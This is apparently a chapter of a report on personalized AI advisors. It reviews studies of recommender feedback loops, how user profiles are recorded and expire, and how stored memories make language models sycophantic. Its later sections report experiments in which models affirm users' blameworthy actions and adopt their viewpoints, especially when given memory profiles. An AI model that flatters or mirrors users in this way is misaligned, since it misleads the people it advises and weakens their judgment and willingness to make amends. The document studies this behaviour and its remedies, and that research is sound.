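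Changing the type of content had more effect than changing its source. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. Some users had posts with at least four of these features moved down their feeds, while others saw extra posts of this kind.

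After a week, people who saw fewer such posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. People's anger and sadness also changed while they were scrolling, but not in the survey afterward. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

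The difference from the Facebook results makes sense, because a post from a like-minded friend may well have nothing to do with politics. Only about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw was political, so cutting posts from like-minded friends is a blunt way to reduce hostility. However, Piccardi and colleagues measured opinions only a day after their study ended, so nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted.

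### Why switching the algorithm off changed so little

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that found a shift in opinion and a reason it might last. The study included 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. At the time, X offered a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user followed and an algorithmic feed that also included posts from other accounts. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks.

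Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative on current issues than those who did not. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change.

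An effect of this size conflicts with the Facebook results less than it first appears to, because Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on their own measures but not somewhat smaller ones, and they asked about different attitudes.

The other 3,759 participants had already been using the algorithm. Those who switched it off showed no comparable change, and a small sample can't explain this because the group was three times as large. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain it. The algorithm showed users posts from strangers, including conservative activists, and some users followed them. Among former users of the chronological feed, 8.0 percent of those who stayed on it followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 11.7 percent of those who switched. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching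 off the algorithm would not have removed them. The researchers found that the chronological feed would have shown 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts to people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm.

This mechanism could also help explain why Meta's experiments found such small effects. The experiments changed the feeds of people who had used the algorithm for years and had long since chosen whom to follow.

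But the asymmetry comes from comparing different people. The experiment never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same person, so it did not directly test whether the new opinions would have faded. Those who began on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were slightly older and more educated. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might account for some of it. There is stronger evidence that people keep following the new accounts after the algorithm is switched off than that they keep the new opinions.

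X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for both groups, from 5.4 to 9.3 percent for Democrats and from 52.4 to 54.2 percent for Republicans and Independents. A system that only reflected its users would not have shown Democrats more conservative posts, so the shift in opinion was more than simple reinforcement. The shift seemed to come mainly from Republicans and Independents, who were presumably more receptive, though the sample was too small to be sure. For a personalized advisor, this suggests that the provider's influence is as much a risk as the reinforcement of users' habits.

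### What the experiments were too short to show

A feedback loop needs many rounds to build up, and a session on Liu and colleagues' site had only four choices. Even three months is short compared with the years that most participants, including the control groups, had already spent using recommender systems. These experiments can therefore measure the effect of changing the system now, but they can't show what the participants would have been like without it.

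Averages can also hide a small group that reacts strongly. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, interest in politics or use of YouTube, but they could not rule out such a group. They also held the supply of videos fixed. On a real platform, creators make more of whatever the algorithm rewards, and an experiment on individual users does not measure that.

The claim about entrenchment has the least evidence. Researchers measured what people watched, played and followed, and some changes in that behavior lasted. They did not measure anything like working hours or time with family.

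### What carries over to an advisor

The most useful lesson is that a slanted set of options can change what people do without changing what they believe. Suppose the woman with the promotion offer asks her assistant for four things to consider, and because of her profile, three of them favor accepting. She might take the job while still believing as firmly as before that evenings are for family, so a survey of her values would not detect the assistant's influence.

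Hosseinmardi and colleagues' more comforting result, that viewers' own choices outweigh the recommendations, probably applies less well to AI advisors. A YouTube viewer can see dozens of alternatives, search for others or arrive from another site. The woman gets one reply, with no list of the points it left out. She can ask the advisor for the case against the job, which a recommendation sidebar doesn't allow, but only if she thinks to ask.

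Persistence is likely to be a bigger problem for an advisor than for a feed. The equivalents of a followed account are the lines added to her profile and, more importantly, her decisions. If she accepts the promotion, turning off the assistant's memory will not reverse that decision. A provider that switches memory off for long-standing users and sees no change may conclude that memory is harmless, even though it has already affected their lives. A better test would randomly assign new users to have memory or not from the start.

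Yu and colleagues' banner failed, so a reminder may not be enough. Telling the woman to consider her own values may do little if the advisor still selects what goes into its reply in the same way. The comparison is loose, since a banner about news is easier to ignore than an advisor's question, which the user is expected to answer.

The small effects on political opinion are weak evidence of how much an AI advisor would influence its users. Most of the participants were adults with long-held views on party politics, which they also heard about from many other sources. They were scrolling or watching videos and had not asked for guidance. A person who asks an advisor about something she hasn't decided, and gets a reply written for her, could be much easier to influence. Only experiments with such conversations can show how much easier.

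Spotify's finding that personalization made users less alike may not hold for AI advisors. A recommender picks from work by many people, while a single model writes all of an advisor's replies. Two users with different profiles could get different recommendations supported by the same few kinds of reasons. The recommendations would be diverse by these studies' measures, but the reasoning behind them would still be narrow, which matters for users' judgment.

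The bot method, at least, can be applied to AI advisors almost unchanged. A designer can ask the model the same question with and without the user's profile, then compare the options and reasons it gives. Repeating this as the profile grows would show whether the range of options and reasons shrinks over time, as the definition of a filter bubble requires.

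## Choosing what the user model records

A designer has to decide what goes into a user's profile before an advisor can use it to narrow its replies. Most of what a system can collect is behavior, because people act all day and seldom state their values. Every evening adds more entries to the woman's calendar, but she mentioned only once that evenings are for family. A designer who weights this data by volume will build a detailed model of her habits and mistake it for a model of what she wants.

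### Why behavior is poor evidence of values

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model people with *inconsistent preferences*, whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want on reflection. They introduce the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

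In the model, a person goes through a stream of items, such as videos. An impulsive part of her moves on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. A reflective part decides whether to stay only when the impulsive part is quiet. Four quantities matter:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective part.
- $W$ is what she could have gained elsewhere in the same time.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective part still wants more.
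- $p$ is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive part, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness."

The reflective part gets something out of the first $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Impulse then carries her through another $p/(1-p)$ items, each of which costs her $W$. If she uses the service at all, the expected length of her session $T$ and her expected net benefit $S$ are

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

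With $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$, $q = 1/2$ and $p = 0$, she watches two items on average and gains 4. Now the provider changes the content, and the average session grows to three items. Her benefit rises to 6 if the change raised $q$ to 2/3, but falls to 3 if it raised $p$ to 1/2 instead. The provider sees three items either way. If $q$ stays at 1/2 and $p$ reaches 0.8, she watches six items on average and gains nothing. Any further rise in $p$ makes her quit altogether, so engagement is highest just before she leaves.

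The provider in this model sincerely wants its users to be happy, so good intentions would not protect an advisor whose provider treats long conversations or obedient users as signs of success.

Behavior isn't always misleading, though. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones shown. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. A designer therefore has to check separately for each subject whether users' behavior differs from their values.

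The model only partly fits the woman. It treats the reflective part's preferences as the real ones, the kind of philosophical choice Frankfurt and Watson disagreed about. It also leaves out constraints on her choices. If her manager schedules calls at six, her late evenings reveal little about what either part of her prefers.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checks that an advisor could adapt. A platform can ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they did. It can also insert a break and see whether they leave. The advisor could ask the woman on Monday how many late evenings she wants that week. It could also check whether she usually goes home when someone cancels the six o'clock call. If she does, she probably isn't staying late because she prefers it.

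### Testimony and sensor data

The obvious corrective is testimony, meaning what the user tells the system about herself. Her account of what she stands for has an authority that her calendar lacks, but it also introduces its own errors.

People often have no answer ready when asked what they want. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) points out that people must make an effort to reflect on their goals and uncertainties before they can state them, and that AI systems tend to treat a user's intent as coherent and stable even when it isn't. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, take the more radical view that preferences arise through a person's dealings with other people and things. If that is right, an advisor that asks the woman what she wants helps form her answer. The profile should then store the question along with the reply, since almost anyone will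 say yes to "Is family important to you?"

People also like to look good, and Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, reduced this problem by asking people about someone else. Their 20 participants, Americans aged 19 to 24, said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Each then arranged a feed for a fictional person. These feeds were higher in quality than one built to maximize engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. An advisor could borrow the method by asking the woman what she would tell a friend with the same offer. The study can't show how common such gaps are, because the researchers excluded people without one. The participants also blamed the algorithm for the gap, which is more flattering than blaming their own choices.

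A system can distort a user's testimony while recording it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT accounts of people who donated their data. A language model judged 77 percent of the entries to be direct statements or paraphrases of what users had written, and 14 percent to be logical inferences. It found little or no support for the other 9 percent, though some of those may have come from uploaded files that it didn't see. The record was fairly faithful overall, but when one user asked for "bands like Nirvana," ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That mistake is harmless when the subject is music, but the same kind of error could turn the woman's request for help with a performance review into a lasting ambition.

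Sensor data is what devices and accounts collect without anyone reporting it, such as step counts, locations, screenshots and incoming mail. It captures things that people forget or wouldn't admit, but some of it isn't about them at all. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns such data into short statements about the user. In one test, 18 people each gave it 200 of their emails and judged 76 percent of the statements they checked to be accurate. One participant found that the system had taken a phishing email as evidence of a personal interest. Another occasionally ordered food delivery, and the system inferred that they valued convenience and would pay for it.

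The first author also gave the system step counts and exercise logs. It inferred, with a confidence of 0.6, that he was "prioritizing their paper deadline over routine physical exercise." This may well have been true, but a sprained ankle could cause the same drop in steps, and "prioritizing" is a claim about his values. The demonstration involved only one person, so it doesn't show how often such inferences are wrong.

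The calendar is probably more reliable than the woman's memory about how often she works late, but it can only give the advisor a reason to ask about her values.

### A feedback loop in numbers

A small calculation shows how a feedback loop between advice and record can turn a moderate habit into an extreme one.

Let $h$ be the chance that the woman works late on an evening when she follows her own habit, so $h = 0.6$. Suppose the advisor makes a suggestion every evening. She follows it with probability $a = 0.5$ and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The advisor always suggests the commoner option in her record, which is working late. The share of evenings on which she works late is then

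$$s = a + (1-a)h = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8.$$

The record now overstates her habit by 20 percentage points, although nothing about her has changed yet.

Habits usually follow behavior to some extent. Suppose that after each round, which might be a month, hers moves halfway toward what she has been doing:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \tfrac{1}{2}(s - h) = h + \tfrac{1}{2}a(1-h).$$

Her habit goes from 0.6 to 0.7, then 0.775, then about 0.83. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 1, so after ten rounds it is about 0.98. The starting point matters only because it determines which option is more common. If two people begin at 0.49 and 0.51, the advisor will push the first toward never working late and the second toward always doing so.

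A different rule removes the amplification. Suppose the advisor suggests working late in proportion to her past behavior, on a share $r$ of evenings. Then

$$s = ar + (1-a)h,$$

and if $r = h$, then $s = h$. Her habit and her record both stay at 0.6 on average. Chance can still move them. If she happens to work late on four evenings out of five in one week and the advisor uses only that week's record, $r$ becomes 0.8 and the expected share for the following week rises to 0.7. Proportional suggestions are also poor advice. The advisor would tell her to work late on three evenings in five only because she already does.

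A better remedy is for the system to log its own suggestions and subtract their effect. When it has always suggested working late, rearranging the first equation gives

$$h = \frac{s-a}{1-a} = \frac{0.8-0.5}{0.5} = 0.6.$$

This requires knowing $a$, which can't be inferred from the behavior alone. A woman who ignores all advice and works late on 80 percent of evenings would produce the same record. But if the advisor sometimes suggests going home, the actual user will work late on only $(1-a)h = 0.3$ of those evenings, and the difference between 0.8 and 0.3 is $a$. The advisor can measure $h$ directly on evenings when it makes no suggestion.

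The correction has limits even if the model is right. It multiplies any error in $s$ by $1/(1-a)$, which here doubles it. After 20 evenings, the standard error would be about 0.09 for $s$ and 0.18 for $h$, even if the system knew $a$ exactly. The formula fails for someone who always follows the advice ($a = 1$), because her behavior no longer reflects her own habit. It also recovers only the current habit. In the second round it correctly gives 0.7, but only an older, dated entry would show that the figure used to be 0.6.

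The model is crude. It keeps $a$ constant, whereas *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who gives advice more weight after following it. If $a$ rose to 0.8, each round would close 40 percent of the remaining distance instead of 25. People may also follow advice more readily when it matches what they already wanted to do, which would make the estimate of $a$ unreliable. The model leaves out anything that might counter the drift, such as her family complaining or her getting tired of the office. The halfway step is arbitrary, and few people consult an advisor every evening. The calculation shows that an initially accurate record and an innocent-looking rule can produce a loop, but it doesn't show how fast real people would drift.

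*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa et al., 2019) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which a user's interest in an item can change each time the system shows it. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, showing an item repeatedly will eventually move the user's interest arbitrarily far from where it began. In the simulations, interest rose when the user clicked on an item and fell when the user ignored it. Systems with perfect knowledge of the user drove interests to extremes faster than systems that had to learn by trial and error. Improving an advisor's recall therefore won't prevent a feedback loop and might speed it up.

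### Separate fields, with sources and dates

The profile from the promotion example had four lines that looked alike. A better profile would put habits, stated values and aspirations in separate fields and give every entry a source, a date and a confidence level. The confidence figures below are illustrative.

| Entry | Field | Source and date | Confidence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works late on 60 percent of evenings | Habit | Calendar, last three months, before any suggestions | 0.7, since some bookings fall through | Recalculate monthly |
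| Evenings are for family | Stated value | Her own words, last spring | 1.0 that she said it | Ask when a decision depends on it |
| Wants to run a department one day | Aspiration | Her own words, once, during a performance review | 0.5 that she still wants it | Ask before using it in career advice |
| Puts career first | Unconfirmed guess | Inferred from her questions about work | 0.2 | Delete after a month unless she confirms it |

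The fields matter because they limit what each kind of evidence can change. Another late evening should alter the first line. A hundred late evenings should not rewrite the second, though they are a good reason to ask her whether it still holds. (Lang would go further and keep paired models of the present and the aspirational self.)

Existing profiles make it hard to tell a user's goals from their preferences. Dash and colleagues sorted the mental states in ChatGPT's entries into categories. One category, "desires," covered preferences, wishes, aspirations and goals, and appeared in 73 percent of the entries that described a user's state of mind. An advisor needs to know which of these it has, because it should treat a wish to run a department very differently from a preference for short emails.

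Each entry's source should lead back to something the user said or did. Dash and colleagues compared entries with a user's history and found more overlap when they included memories from past conversations in the comparison, which suggests that old entries may influence new ones. If the system guesses that the woman is ambitious and later cites that guess to support the entry "puts career first," it has no new evidence.

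Confidence scores can be informative. In the email test by Shaikh and colleagues, participants confirmed every top-scored statement they checked, and when the scores were wrong, they were usually too low. But the scores estimate whether a statement is true, not whether the user endorses what it describes. In one of their illustrations, the system recorded someone viewing ice cream recipes while writing and later sending some to a colleague during a meeting. It merged these two incidents into a general trait, "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", and raised its confidence from 6 to 10 out of 10 without asking whether the person minded.

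### Expiry

Old entries should lose influence, but at different rates. Shaikh and colleagues had a language model assign each statement its own decay rate $\alpha$. When the system searches the profile, it multiplies a statement's relevance $r$ by a factor that shrinks with age in days:

$$\tilde r = r\,e^{-2\alpha \cdot \text{age}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a statement that is 30 days old keeps about 0.25% of its weight. This suits an assistant that helps with today's draft. In a life advisor, it would favor habits over stated values, because the calendar renews the entry about the woman's late evenings every night, while the weight of the value she stated last spring keeps shrinking.

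Habits and guesses can therefore expire automatically, but the advisor should ask the user about a stated value that has grown old. It might ask, "You told me last spring that evenings are for family. Is that still how you see it?" She can answer in a few seconds, and her answer gives the entry a new date.

An expired entry doesn't have to be deleted. When new evidence reduces a statement's confidence to zero, Shaikh and colleagues' system leaves it out of searches by default but keeps it where the user can see it. An advisor that did the same could show the woman that her 70 percent used to be 60. Keeping old entries leaves a longer record for a hacker or a court to obtain, so she should be able to erase them for good.

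### Deliberate exploration

*Exploration* means sometimes departing from what the record favors in order to learn something. For example, the advisor could learn how much the woman follows advice by suggesting that she go home. Schiller and colleagues discuss a common definition of a good assistant as one that meets the user's expectations by choosing actions that avoid surprising the user. An advisor that followed this definition strictly would never explore.

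Language models may not explore much on their own. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) sent 54 people, mostly young adults at universities, daily messages about physical activity for four weeks. Each message used one of four techniques, such as stressing the benefits of exercise or comparing the person with others. When a language model chose the technique, it stressed benefits in 60 to 70 percent of messages. A *bandit* algorithm, which favors options that have worked but keeps testing uncertain ones, spread its choices more evenly.

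Participants didn't find the messages more helpful with the added variety. They rated messages written by a language model 3.79 out of 5 on average, whether the model or the bandit had picked the technique. Some of the nine people interviewed valued the variety, and one said that people left to choose for themselves would "only stick to like one type." Nine volunteers from a study that many participants left early are weak evidence, but the equal ratings at least suggest that some exploration needn't make an advisor less useful.

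Exploration also carries a risk. Jiang and colleagues found that adding randomness usually slows the drift toward extremes but can speed it up by revealing which items hook the user fastest. Similarly, an experiment that measures how readily the woman follows advice would also show which suggestions sway her most, and the advisor's provider would be tempted to exploit that. The system should use the results to correct its record, never to find the most effective way to pressure her. Jiang and colleagues' remedy was to keep adding new items so that the system need not show any of them endlessly. For an advisor, this could mean limiting how often it repeats a suggestion.

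The stakes should limit what an advisor varies at random. It shouldn't randomize its verdict on a job offer, but it can vary which considerations it raises first or make no suggestion on some evenings. It should tell the user that it does this.

### Letting the user inspect and edit the record

Users write little of their own profiles. In Dash and colleagues' data, only 4 percent of entries followed an explicit request to remember or change something. The woman needs to see what the system has written about her, but visible profiles with controls have mixed results.

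*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2021 with 102 American voters. Each person spent about an hour voting 30 articles up or down in a political news recommender. Half could also see the interests and political leanings the system had inferred for them on 11 topics, and change these with sliders.

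The researchers scored the recommendations from 0 for centrist to 2 for extreme and divided people into thirds by their starting score. In the middle and top thirds, people with sliders ended with recommendations about 0.4 points less extreme, while the comparison group changed little. In the lowest third, the average score rose by 0.15 with sliders and fell by 0.12 without them. The rise could have been chance, because only the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. That comparison included about 34 people and was one of many. Some people may still plausibly use more control to move toward the extremes. Political variety within a person's recommendations fell by about the same amount in both groups.

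People who had sliders agreed more strongly that they had learned how news recommenders work. But both groups believed that they had seen diverse views. The researchers showed only the group without sliders a chart of the political leanings of the articles they had been reading. The chart substantially reduced that group's agreement that the articles were diverse.

An advisor should therefore show the woman its past advice as well as her profile. She might learn more from a list of its last twenty suggestions about work, with a count of how many favored working more, than from any line about her character.

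Controls also have drawbacks. People with sliders reported enjoying the news system less, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which users struggled with such features and misunderstood how their actions shaped their feeds. Many people will never open the page, so the default rules for fields, sources and expiry have to work without their input.

The wording of entries matters too. A participant in Shaikh and colleagues' study said of an accurate statement that "it feels kind of weird seeing this in writing." A blunt entry such as "puts career first" might hurt the woman or persuade her that it is true. "Most of your questions since January have been about work" gives her evidence that she can interpret herself.

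She should be able to change any entry, but the advisor should ask whether the entry is wrong or she just doesn't want to see it. If the 60 percent includes canceled meetings, her correction improves the record. If the figure is right and she would rather not see it, she can still delete it, but the advisor should tell her that it will no longer be able to compare how she spends her evenings with what she says they are for.

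## Keeping remembered profiles from producing agreement

Even an accurate profile with careful labels can make an advisor too agreeable. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Jain and colleagues distinguish two forms. In *agreement sycophancy*, the model protects the user's good opinion of herself. In *perspective sycophancy*, it adopts her viewpoint, whether or not it tells her she is right.

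Suppose the woman with the promotion offer works through her daughter's birthday dinner and asks her assistant whether she was wrong. Answering that any committed professional would have done the same is agreement sycophancy. Treating the evening as a scheduling problem for a rising manager is perspective sycophancy, which she may not notice because the reply contains neither praise nor a verdict. The profile entry "puts career first" could prompt either reply. Some mirroring is useful, since advice that ignored her values would be worse. It becomes a problem when the profile changes the answer to a question it shouldn't affect, such as whether she owes her daughter an apology.

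### What agreement does to people

Language models often side with their users even without memory. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured this in 11 models, using three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault; in all of these, the community had blamed the poster
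- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature

The article, published in *Science*, reports that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans," which almost certainly means a difference of 49 percentage points rather than a relative increase. On the advice questions, human replies affirmed the user 39 percent of the time, and the article puts the models' average 48 higher. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes the chart of individual models, which range from 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate. A relative increase of 48 percent would put the average only 19 points above the human rate, lower than any individual model. So the models' average was about 87 percent, more than twice the human rate. The 49 is probably the mean of this 48 and the figures for the other two sets, 51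 and 47.

The researchers based the 87 percent only on replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which for the median model were 885 of the 3,027, so it is not the share of all replies that approve. On the Reddit disputes, the models cleared the poster in 51 percent of cases. The human figure is zero only because the researchers chose posts that the community had condemned. The models are also old by now. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, dates the tests to March through August 2025 and lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 among the models.

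The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either backed or blamed them. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either backed or blamed them.

People the AI agreed with felt more certain that they were in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior, by 28 and 21 percent in the imagined disputes and 10 percent in the real ones. In letters to the other person, 50 percent of the people the AI agreed with apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those it criticized.

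Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the AI that gave them 6 to 9 percent more in the two experiments that report percentages, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. This preference is one reason training a model on users' approval can make it more sycophantic.

Two safeguards, a neutral, machine-like tone and a label saying that an AI wrote the reply, did not weaken the effect on participants' judgment. Participants trusted labeled advice less, but it swayed them just as much. The effect was stronger among people who considered the advisor objective. This is a concern for an advisor that can quote a user's own calendar, because doing so may make it seem more objective.

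The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from agreement, because they had no neutral condition. The researchers told the critical chatbot in the third experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," so some of the difference may come from people softening their position when criticized. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so the agreeable chatbot may sometimes have been right. Apart from the letters, the experiments measured what people said they would do after a single exchange.

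### What a profile adds

Nobody in those experiments had a memory profile. To test the effect of adding one, Jain and colleagues had a model condense each of their 38 students' two-week histories into a profile. They then asked five models about ten everyday disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the narrator. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the narrator had done anything wrong.

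| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with memory profile | Change with full conversation history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 points |

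The paper gives these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points. With a profile, the share of replies in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault therefore rose from about three in ten to about three in four.

For three of the models, a short profile increased agreement more than the whole conversation it came from, most likely because the researchers paired the profile with an instruction to personalize the reply. Some of the increase did not require personal details. When the context was filled with unrelated factual conversations, agreement rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. The researchers could not test the commercial assistants' memory features directly and built the profiles with a simple method from earlier research, so those features may behave differently.

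To measure perspective sycophancy, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain policies on ten US political topics, with and without a student's full history, and asked the student how closely each explanation matched their views. The history alone made no significant difference. But when a model inferred a student's politics very accurately, students rated the match a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than when it could infer nothing. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to agreement sycophancy. Better memory may therefore make an advisor more likely to adopt the user's viewpoint, even if it flatters the user no more than before.

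*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found a smaller effect in a larger test. It used 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular fictional user, and counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the failure rate by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect on the failure rate.

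That last result seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that even irrelevant context can increase agreement, but the difference may come from the questions. The Meta team wrote each message to suit its fictional user, so the matching profile was likely to support the claim in it. The students' profiles were unrelated to the disputes, which involved other people. A profile may therefore cause agreement both by supplying the user's view of the matter and by making the model more accommodating in general.

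The profile had a weaker effect when about 32,000 tokens of math and science conversation separated it from the message, adding 3.9 points instead of 7. Models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement, who may be the people who most need a second opinion. Even without a profile, models did so 34 percent of the time with these users, compared with 14 percent for the most open ones.

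### What the notes leave out

Part of the problem arises before the model writes anything, during *extraction*, when a memory system picks out pieces of a conversation to store. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, studied this step with MIST, a benchmark of 598 multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and morals. For each question, language models wrote an earlier conversation in which a user held a mistaken belief or, for the moral questions, a principle that would excuse the option most people consider wrong.

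A model then answered the question with no history, with the full conversation, or with notes that a commercial memory system had taken. Let $y_i^0$ be its answer to question $i$ with no history, $y_i$ its answer with history or notes, $\hat y_i$ the correct answer and $y_i^*$ the answer the user's belief favors. The score is

$$\text{sycophancy} = P(y_i = y_i^* \mid y_i^0 = \hat y_i),$$

the share of questions the model gets right on its own but then answers the user's way.

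GPT-5.2 scored 5.7 percent on the moral questions with the full conversation. With notes, it scored 18.1 percent using Zep, 34.3 percent using MemOS and 41.2 percent using Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6 percent with the full conversation to 40.2 percent with Mem0. On science and medicine questions, GPT-5.2 never exceeded 3.7 percent. A personal advisor gets far more moral questions, which the model can't settle by relying on a fact.

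The notes did so much damage because they kept the user's opinion and dropped the assistant's reply. On the moral questions, Mem0 stored an average of 1.3 notes per conversation. Its score was almost the same whether the assistant in the earlier conversation had supported the user's belief (43.7 percent) or challenged it (42.1 percent). Zep retained more of the assistant's side, and its score fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent when the assistant had objected. If the user had conceded the point, Mem0's score dropped to 6.9 percent. So if the woman once said that children don't remember missed birthdays, and the advisor disagreed, her profile might hold the claim without the objection.

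The wording around the notes also mattered. Presenting the full conversation as a set of memories raised sycophancy, which fits the suspicion that the instruction to personalize explains part of Jain and colleagues' result.

Two other benchmarks confirm that the weakness is widespread. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested six models on 1,700 questions about irrelevant personal references, repetition and sycophancy. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26 to 61 percent. When a user wanted backing in a moral or social dilemma, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting fell from 83 to between 43 and 51 out of 100. The memory systems returned notes even when none were relevant. The models also gave the notes more than twice as much attention, relative to length, as the question itself. (Attention here means the internal weight a model puts on each piece of text, which is only a rough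 guide to what caused its answer.)

Pulipaka and colleagues included 200 sycophancy items in PersistBench, and the median model failed about 97 percent of them. A model failed an item if any of its three replies was sycophantic, and the failure rate, like the one for the benchmark's leakage items, doesn't measure how often users encounter the problem. Items that invited the model to confirm the user's self-image caused the most failures, which is worrying for an advisor that stores aspirations.

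### Better notes and stricter filters

Deleting the profile is the simplest remedy, but it also removes the profile's benefits. Several researchers therefore measured both sycophancy and the use of helpful memories. In the comparison below, Bensal and colleagues' figures come from MIST's moral questions, with Mem0 as the starting point, and from a separate test of factual recall.

| Remedy | Sycophancy | Useful memory |
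|---|---|---|
| Send only memories very similar to the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Failures fell from 88% to 14% | Failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97% |
| Have another model choose the memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Almost unchanged | Failures rose from 19% to 27% |
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken (Bensal and colleagues) | Fell from 41.0% to 26.5% | Recall fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
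| Store the assistant's replies too (Bensal and colleagues) | Fell to 20.3% | Recall rose to 75.2% |
| Store a summary of the whole conversation (Bensal and colleagues) | Fell to 12.8% | Recall rose to 75.7% |

Filtering remembered notes by similarity works mainly by removing nearly all of them, including some that should stay. In the promotion example, a strict filter could drop "evenings are for family" and keep "puts career first," the note that encourages agreement. Hu and colleagues found the same weakness with questions that only seemed to concern a user's interests. The memory systems retrieved closely matching notes, which misled the models.

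A smarter filter would have to recognize which memories are harmful. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict when notes would make a model abandon a correct answer, and most did poorly. Hu and colleagues tested methods that had the model check its notes for relevance, or that condensed the notes, before it replied. The most effective of these methods improved the OP-Bench score by up to 20 percent but lowered recall by up to 8.5 percent. The methods that did not affect recall improved the score by at most 6.7 percent.

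Better notes are more promising because they didn't reduce recall in this test, but they have other drawbacks. Bensal and colleagues labeled the assistant's replies as the user's so that Mem0 would store them, and Mem0 then often recorded the mistake and its correction as a single confused opinion held by the user. Their summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so the summaries would probably get worse over months of use. A designer could avoid both problems by storing the correction as its own entry, with its source and date, next to the user's claim.

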